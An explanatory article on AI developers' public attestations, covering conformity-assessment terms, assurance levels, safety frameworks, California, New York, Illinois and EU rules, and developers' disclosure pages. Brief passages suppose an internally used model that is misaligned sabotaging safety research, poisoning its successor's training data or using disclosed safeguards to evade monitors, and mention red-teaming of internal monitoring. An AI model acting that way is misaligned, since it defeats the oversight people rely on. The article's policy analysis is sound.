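# Public attestation pages and annual conformance attestations by AI developers

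## What is a public attestation, and who stands behind it?

A public attestation is a dated, publicly posted statement that an organisation has met certain stated requirements. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use these statements to tell customers, regulators and the public which safety rules they follow. The requirements may come from a law, a technical standard or a promise the company wrote itself. A web page that carries these statements is a public attestation page. A statement that the issuer renews every year, for a stated period or date, is an annual conformance attestation. No single standard defines either term, and attestations range from a company's own signed declaration about itself to an outside auditor's report. Some laws now require developers to publish and renew such statements, but many attestations are voluntary.

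### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Most of the useful terms are older than the AI industry. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, maintain a common vocabulary for checking products, services and organisations. The current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The statement conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

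The name of an attestation depends on who issues it. A declaration is a first-party attestation, in which the supplier vouches for its own product or organisation. Certification is a third-party attestation, issued by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. In accreditation, a third party attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. Customers and regulators count as second parties, and ISO/IEC has no special word for the attestations they issue. A consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's control is still doing first-party work, so an attestation may still be first-party even if the developer's page mentions outside experts.

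Attestation is the last of several steps. Testing follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic, such as how often a model gives usable answers to questions about making a toxin. An audit gathers information and assesses it objectively against requirements that the parties fixed beforehand. Someone then reviews the findings and decides whether they show that the requirements are met. Nobody issues a statement until that decision is made. AI researchers also speak of evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. An evaluation can produce a number without comparing it to a requirement. A developer that reports a score of 40 per cent on a hazard test has evaluated its model, but it has not attested anything until it states which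 requirement the score satisfies and somebody takes responsibility for that statement.

Accountants use "attestation" in another sense. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, defines an attestation engagement as one where someone other than the accountant measures a subject against criteria. The accountant then reports on whether the result is free from material misstatement. "Attestation" can therefore refer to a company's own signed statement or to an outsider's check of that statement.

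Manufacturers were issuing declarations about their own goods long before AI companies did. ISO and IEC had published criteria for a "supplier's declaration of conformity" by 1996 and replaced them with a full standard in 2004. Part of the appeal is cost, since a manufacturer can declare conformity itself and skip the testing laboratory, as BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17050-1:2010* (2010) explains. Regulators accept this for some goods but not others. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission lets many manufacturers report on their own products but requires an accepted laboratory to test children's products. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, cites this example in its proposal to bring the practice to AI. Each supplier of an AI service would complete a document covering the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance.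 FactSheets would be voluntary at first, and suppliers would run their own tests. The IBM researchers recognised that suppliers free to choose their metrics and test conditions might choose flattering ones. They proposed standardising the metrics so precisely that customers could reproduce the results, which would spare the industry the burden of third-party testing. They also warned that requiring outside validation while the requirements were still immature could stifle a young industry.

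### Six parts of an attestation

ISO/IEC 17050-1, *Conformity assessment* (2004), sets minimum contents for a supplier's declaration. Its rules can be regrouped into six parts that a reader can look for in any attestation, whoever issues it.

| Part | What a reader should be able to find | ISO/IEC's rule for suppliers' declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the issuer asserts | A statement of conformity |
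| Criteria | The requirements behind the claim | A complete and clear list of the standards or other requirements |
| Scope | The models, products, sites and period that the claim covers | Identification of the product, process, system, person or body |
| Evidence | The tests, audits or records that support the claim | Results of a suitable assessment must exist; citing them is optional |
| Attester | Who signs and answers for the claim | The issuer's name and address; the signatory's name, function and signature |
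| Date | When the issuer made the claim and how long it holds | Date and place of issue, and any limit on validity |

ISO/IEC requires every declaration to be based on the results of testing, auditing, inspection or a similar activity by a first, second or third party. But the issuer can choose whether to mention those results, so a declaration can meet the standard without showing readers any evidence.

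ISO/IEC also recommends that the person who reviews the results be someone other than the signatory. The issuer must have procedures for re-evaluating the declaration when the product's design changes significantly, when the standard changes, or when information suggests that the product may no longer conform. ISO/IEC discourages the term "self-certification" because readers could mistake a supplier's own declaration for one from a certification body. BSI, Britain's national standards body, still describes the ISO/IEC standard for these declarations as a way for a manufacturer to "self-certify its product".

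### A specimen: Akka's attestation of April 2026

Akka Technologies is a software company that builds AI features into its platform for distributed systems. Its *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020 — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence Compliance Attestation* (2026) is a typical self-issued document and contains all six parts.

Michael Nash, Akka's chief information security officer, signed the attestation on 20 April 2026 and set it for annual review, but gave no expiry date. He is also responsible for the AI management system that the document describes, and Akka names no separate reviewer. The attestation applies worldwide to AI systems within the platform, internal AI tools and AI services bought from other companies, but Akka does not list individual systems or versions.

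Akka calls the document a "compliance attestation" in its title, but in the text it confirms only "alignment" with ISO/IEC TR 24028 and adds that this is not "a guarantee of absolute compliance".

Nash cites internal assessment, documented evidence and professional judgment as evidence. Akka reports that all six of its controls are implemented and describes each in a paragraph, but gives no test results. The certificates and audit reports it lists as third-party assurance belong to Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. They cover the infrastructure on which Akka's AI runs, not how Akka tests or governs the AI itself. Akka describes its own management systems as "aligned" with the relevant ISO/IEC standards, which is a weaker claim than certification.

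The criteria are the most puzzling part, because ISO/IEC TR 24028 contains no threshold to pass or fail. The technical report, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), surveys threats to AI systems, such as poisoned training data, and ways to reduce them. Its scope expressly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness. Akka acknowledges that the document is a technical report "rather than a requirements standard" and does not provide for formal third-party certification.

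Strictly speaking, conforming to the report can mean very little, because attestation in the ISO/IEC sense needs specified requirements and a survey supplies none. Akka may mean that it read the report and took account of each topic. An outsider could check that, and would find at least one apparent gap. The report has a section on controllability, including control points for a human in the loop, but none of Akka's six controls mentions the subject. The most likely reading is that Akka drew up the six controls with the report as a guide and now attests that it has put them in place. In that case, the criteria are Akka's own six controls, and the 100 per cent is its score against them.

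Under IAASB rules, accountants must determine before accepting an engagement that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the intended users will be able to see them. Akka's controls are relevant and easy to follow. It is harder to call them reliable, because several depend on phrases such as "where appropriate" and "to the extent practicable", which two assessors could apply quite differently. It is also difficult for any company to write neutral criteria for itself. These weaknesses don't make the document dishonest, and Akka is frank about most of its limits. A customer learns that a named officer took responsibility, on a given day, for a description of how the company governs its AI, which has some value, though less than a customer might expect from the title.

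### Limited and reasonable assurance

Nobody outside Akka checked the attestation. When an independent practitioner does check a company's statement, the resulting report gives an assurance level, which reflects how much work the practitioner did to support the conclusion. The IAASB recognises two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, roughly "in our opinion, this statement is correct". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, roughly "nothing came to our attention to make us think this statement is materially wrong".

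Reasonable assurance requires more work than limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, a practitioner must examine the internal controls behind the statement and do more than ask staff to confirm that the company has put them in place. For limited assurance, it can be enough to consider how the company prepared its information and concentrate on the areas where errors are likely. The work must still raise a reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

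Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which they equate with limited assurance, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, query it through its programming interface and largely accept what the company tells them. They may find a dangerous capability that standard tests bring out, but they would miss a gap between the company's documents and its practice. Level 2, which corresponds to reasonable assurance, takes months. The auditors interview staff, read internal records and rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, so they can catch such gaps in the areas they examine. Level 1 costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, though this figure is very uncertain, and level 2 costs $1 million or more. Neither level offers much protection against a company that sets out to deceive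 its auditors. Levels 3 and 4 would address deception, but in January 2026 the group considered them not yet feasible and said current practice reached level 1 at most.

An assurance level describes confidence in the conclusion, whether or not it is favorable. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Safety frameworks, conformance and adequacy

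Like Akka, developers of the most capable models measure themselves against their own rules, which they publish in documents called safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published one. A typical framework sets a capability threshold, for instance the point at which a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The developer commits to testing for that capability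 and to having certain security measures and safeguards in place once a model reaches the threshold.

Very few people can see whether a developer follows its published safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the staff who implement a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, and the company's own board, senior management and employees with limited visibility. Developers run the tests on internal systems and report the results to internal decision-makers, so a developer that skipped a test, or ran it on an earlier version of the model, could post the same public page as one that ran the test properly.

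Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party assess whether a company follows its own framework. They call this a compliance review, though "conformance review" is a safer name because the rules are the company's own and may have no legal force. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to contain the risks.

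A developer can pass a conformance review and fail an adequacy review. Cohere's framework, for example, contains four of the nine elements that METR looked for: security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), deployment safeguards, accountability and future updates. In METR's comparison, it has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development. If a reviewer were to find Cohere doing everything its framework requires, Cohere would pass the conformance review. An adequacy reviewer concerned with catastrophic risk would probably still fail it, because the framework does not settle when a model is too dangerous to release. Cohere could reply that it wrote the framework for other harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and METR does note that the framework emphasizes these. The dispute would then be about which risks a framework should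 cover, and more evidence of conformance would not resolve it.

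## What must AI developers publish and renew by law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. None requires a company officer to sign a yearly statement of conformance. Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 an outside auditor must examine each large developer every year and sign the results. The European Union (EU) has a voluntary code under which developers assess themselves every year. EU law also requires signed declarations, but for high-risk uses of AI rather than for frontier models as such.

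### California's SB 53

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

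A large developer must write a safety framework, post it conspicuously on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from the developer's own use of its models. "Catastrophic risk" here means only the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

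For companies of this size, SB 53 settles part of the dispute over frameworks like Cohere's, since a framework that doesn't address capability thresholds would be incomplete. The act makes a company's conformance to its own framework enforceable, but it lets the company decide how high to set its thresholds and doesn't specify which safeguards are adequate. This will probably encourage companies to write vague commitments, which are harder to break.

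The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the review or announce that it took place. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a change could be in force for a month before anyone outside the company learns of it. The act does not define "material", so the developer initially decides which edits count.

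Every frontier developer must also post a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

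To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

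Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about how they implement their frameworks or whether they comply with them. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are not violations. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

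The act's civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, according to the full text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A smaller frontier developer that published a false safety claim would break the act without facing that penalty. Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing the falsehood, which outsiders seldom can, so whistleblower protections matter a good deal. If staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents report a violation to the attorney general, developers may not retaliate against them for it.

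SB 53 does not require developers to sign a yearly statement of conformance. Of the six parts of an attestation, the framework supplies the criteria, and the transparency report supplies some evidence about one model at one date. The law does not require a developer to claim that it met its criteria over the year, or to name a person who answers for that claim. A developer that volunteered such a statement would expose itself to the ban on false statements, while a competitor that made no statement would avoid that risk.

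### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original text with one very close to SB 53. The size thresholds, ten topics, yearly review, 30-day rule, transparency reports, permitted redactions and ban on false statements are nearly the same as in SB 53.

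New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording gives the state a better argument against a vague framework, though no court has yet tested it. Penalties in New York rise to $3 million for each violation after the first. Developers there must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

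New York also has a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Legislators expressly allowed it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to require a conformance statement without a new statute. There is currently no such requirement, and the act does not require an audit.

Large developers must file a "disclosure statement" with this office and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts, but contains nothing about safety. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and being on it does not imply approval.

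Summaries of internal-use assessments are confidential in New York too. The developer and the office must agree on any schedule for submitting them other than quarterly, whereas in California the developer specifies one. The clause that exempts the summaries from New York's public records law cites the wrong section of the act, apparently because of a drafting error.

### Illinois's yearly audit

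Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

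The audit covers one section of the act, which requires the framework, the yearly review, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries, and bans false statements. That section also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the developer has done so. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with a weak framework can still receive a clean report.

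The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. It gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies.

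The resulting report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, their explanation and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility for them;
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information they reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

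The act includes nearly every part of an attestation, including an attester who is not the developer. The main thing it doesn't specify is the assurance level. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without choosing between limited and reasonable assurance. The detailed assessment of controls suggests reasonable assurance, which calls for that kind of work. But two auditors could still do very different amounts of work and both sign a report of "substantial" compliance. Until auditors agree on a method, readers will need the report's methodology section as much as its conclusion.

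Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the act again entitles them to a version "with redactions", so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the first reports cannot be expected before 2028.

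A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that makes a false statement, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement, renewed every year from January 2027, but, like New York's, it covers identity and ownership. Developers must also provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which may make it easier for outsiders to check claims about models.

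### Who may act as an auditor

An audit is of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor. Illinois relies on its general tests of competence and independence and does not license auditors. Two other states have begun to build licensing schemes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026). The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified in support of the Californian bills.

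California passed two measures that work together. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", lawmakers' term for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and only firms and individuals that have joined it may sell or carry out AI audits. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which the coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027.

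So far, Illinois requires frontier developers to hire an auditor but does not license auditors. California will register auditors, but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire one. A firm on California's registry might well use its registration to win work in Illinois. The value of registration as evidence of the quality of that work would depend on standards that California's working groups have yet to write.

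### The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a recognised way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show compliance by other means.

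Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act. They must assess the framework themselves at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think that it has become inadequate or that they are no longer following it. In each assessment, they review whether the framework suits the risks of their models and record any failures to follow it, with the reasons and the corrective steps. The Code thus combines an adequacy review with a conformance review, which none of the three American states does.

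Signatories also give the AI Office a model report for each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they put the model on the market. They update the report when its reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It must also describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

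The public sees much less. Signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. The Code does not require them to publish the yearly assessment. A European regulator may therefore know that a developer broke its own framework in March and fixed the problem in May, but a customer cannot learn this from the developer's website.

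Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, far above any penalty in the state laws.

### Declarations and the public database for high-risk systems

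The AI Act requires a first-party attestation in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Providers must draw up an EU declaration of conformity for each system. The provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, identifying itself and the system, stating that the system meets the Act's requirements, and listing any standards relied on. The declaration must be dated and signed, with the signatory's name and function. This makes the supplier's declaration described in ISO/IEC 17050 a legal duty. The provider must keep the declaration up to date and available to national authorities for ten years, but does not have to renew it annually.

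Providers must also register most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. The database is open to the public, except for a restricted section for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. The declaration is in principle a document for the authorities, but the Act requires providers to upload a copy with their registration, so the public will be able to read many declarations there. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally instead. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, needs a declaration but generally isn't registered in the database.

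These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Illinois's first audit reports could appear at about the same time as the first compulsory European declarations. Unlike the audit reports, a declaration for a recruitment tool covers only that tool, even if it runs on a frontier model, and does not show whether the model's developer follows its safety framework.

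### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What someone must state | How often | By whom | Public? | Maximum penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summaries for each model | Framework reviewed yearly, material changes posted within 30 days; summaries at each deployment | Developer, no signature | Yes, with redactions; internal-use summaries are confidential | $1 million per violation |
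| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, with the framework "in detail"; ownership statement | As in California; ownership statement every two years | Developer | As in California; list of filers is public | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information in the ownership statement |
| Illinois, SB 315: developer's documents | As in California; ownership statement | As in California; ownership statement yearly | Developer | As in New York | As in New York |
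| Illinois, SB 315: audit | Whether the developer has substantially complied | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor, signed | Summary and redacted report | None specified for the auditor |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework, its adequacy and adherence to it; model reports | Framework assessed at least every 12 months; reports by model, with updates | Developer | Summaries only, where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
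| EU declaration of conformity | That a high-risk system meets the AI Act | Once per system, then kept up to date | Provider, signed | Through the database, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million for breach of provider duties |
| EU database | Provider, system, purpose, status | Before sale, then kept up to date | Provider | Yes, with exceptions | As for the declaration |

### Could federal law displace the state laws?

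Congress could override all three state laws, but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. That effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Even if it had succeeded, those states would have lost funding but their laws would have remained in force.

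A statute would be a more serious threat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group criticised it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the midterm elections, notes that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but the administration prefers light regulation and could veto a bill that goes further.

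Federal pre-emption might change what developers must publish less than the debate over it suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier-model provisions of one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely track the three state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, in the US and abroad, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The yearly audit requirement is more vulnerable, since only Illinois has enacted one. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a designated federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

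### How California should put SB 53 into practice

Much of what companies disclose under SB 53 will depend on how officials apply it. In November 2026, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published advice on this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the act as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench bad rules, but if they wait for it, serious harm may come first. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. Later rules can then draw on what companies and public bodies have learned.

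The group asks California to settle some basic questions early, because the first answers will shape practice for years. These include which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The act already requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027 to the definitions that determine which companies are covered, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them. The act's wording on frameworks, "describes how", leaves the level of detail almost entirely open. The group also wants California to strengthen the supply of organisations that can evaluate and assess AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

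The call for more evaluators addresses a weakness in SB 53, which has detailed provisions for trusting developers but few for verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the act gives it no express power to inspect a developer's records or rerun a test. The attorney general can sue, but usually needs grounds for suspicion first. Without an Illinois-style audit, or evaluators whom developers let in voluntarily, California's officials will mostly be comparing one company document with another.

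One of the group's writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The group's advice therefore has a good chance of reaching the people who will apply it, both in government and at AI developers.

### Should the reports on internal models be public?

Suppose a developer finishes a powerful model in January and, until June, uses it only internally to write training code for its successor. SB 53 would not require a transparency report during those months. The state would receive quarterly summaries of any risk assessments, but the public would receive nothing. The model may be most dangerous during this period, because if it were misaligned or compromised, it could use its access to sabotage safety research or poison the successor's training data.

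Charnock and colleagues, researchers in the MATS programme, propose filling this gap with two tiers of disclosure. Developers would give the public high-level or redacted summaries, and give regulators and trusted outsiders the sensitive details through secure channels. The proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

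They list what developers should disclose under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some items would be easy to compare from one year to the next. These include how long models typically run without human steering (minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make the model fool its own monitors. They also include which uses are off limits and roughly how many employees have access. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code currently specifies disclosures of this kind, so two developers could file lawful reports with almost nothing in common.

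They support their case for openness partly with the findings of an outside researcher from METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Public statements also give people a record to check later claims against. And a developer may want to match the stronger safeguards a competitor describes.

Developers have reasons to object. The share of computing power that a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and a sudden jump might push competitors to speed up. Detailed accounts of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can delay some disclosures, publish normalised figures instead of raw ones, and share the rest only with regulators. They accept that a developer whose practices look bad may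 still suffer for disclosing them, but that is a large part of the benefit to the public.

The harder problem is that a summary could omit important detail. "We use the model for coding and research assistance, with human oversight" could describe a company that reviews every change or one that reviews one change in a hundred. Publishing the percentage of changes reviewed, with the period covered and the counting method, would distinguish the two while revealing little about how either company works. SB 53 also requires developers to describe and justify redactions only in documents they publish to comply with the act, so a developer could cut material from a voluntary summary of a confidential report without marking the cuts. The ban on materially misleading statements would still apply, but it is poorly suited to omissions that readers cannot see.

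## What do developers' public pages disclose?

Anthropic and OpenAI each spread their safety promises across a framework written for regulators, an older voluntary policy, technical reports on individual models, and separate pages for customers. Both companies explain their procedures at length and publish many test results, but they disclose much less about whether they followed those procedures over a given year.

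### The pages in late 2026

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. This section lists the versions that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded in November 2025. The companies may have replaced them since SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | Page or document | Latest known date | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary commitments, in its Transparency Hub | 23 July 2026 | Safety practices and the pledges they relate to |
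| Anthropic | System Trust and Reporting | 23 July 2026 | Banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports, legal requests |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Voluntary safety framework, with notes on changes |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Safety framework for SB 53 and other laws |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Voluntary safety framework |
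| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Safety framework for SB 53 and the EU Code |
| OpenAI | Deployment safety | November 2026 | System cards and later additions to them |
| OpenAI | EU AI Act guidance | About 3 November 2026 | Training-data summaries and advice for customers |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Safety framework |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | Safety framework |
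| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Safety framework |
| Microsoft | Report to the OECD | 2 October 2026 | Answers to questions about risk management |

The voluntary commitments section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub is close to a public attestation page. Anthropic names nine pledges, from the G7's code of conduct to an accord on elections, and says how it is "meeting and working towards" its commitments. That wording doesn't show which pledges Anthropic has already met. Anthropic lists the related pledges under each group of practices but doesn't match individual practices to individual promises. Of the six parts of an attestation, the page has a date and a rough set of criteria, but it has no firm claim and no attester, since no named officer signs it.

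The most exact figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Between January and June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States. Anthropic lists three categories of these reports, which add up to 14,825, and doesn't explain the other 254. The figures are useful for judging how Anthropic polices its customers, but they are little help in judging whether its models could help someone build a weapon.

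The "last updated" dates may be unreliable. In a copy saved in May 2026, the hub's model report was dated 20 February 2026 but described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic probably changed the text without changing the date, since it had published a risk report on the previous model, Opus 4.6, only ten days before 20 February.

Anthropic also promises a wider risk report every three to six months, explaining what dangers its models pose and why it continues to develop and deploy them. It calls these reports "subject to review by independent external parties", which doesn't guarantee that anyone outside has reviewed one. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in it, has been able to request such a review, according to Anthropic's notes on its scaling policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its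 bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not used this power, and that Anthropic's report contained a redacted incident.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* collects the company's system cards and the additions it publishes when it updates a model, such as the one for GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. OpenAI launched an earlier hub in May 2025 to give continuing results, because system cards describe a model only at launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Readers can still learn little from current results. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledges that recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, and that the test no longer detects small changes.

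Anyone can read the pages in the table, but some of the documents behind them are available only on request. OpenAI publishes summaries of training data on its *EU AI Act* page, but customers must use a form to request the model documentation relevant to the Act. Anthropic keeps its certificates and audit documents in a trust centre, a site mainly for customers' security and compliance staff.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also take on disclosure duties, though mostly to the AI Office. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the article does not list Meta among the American signatories.

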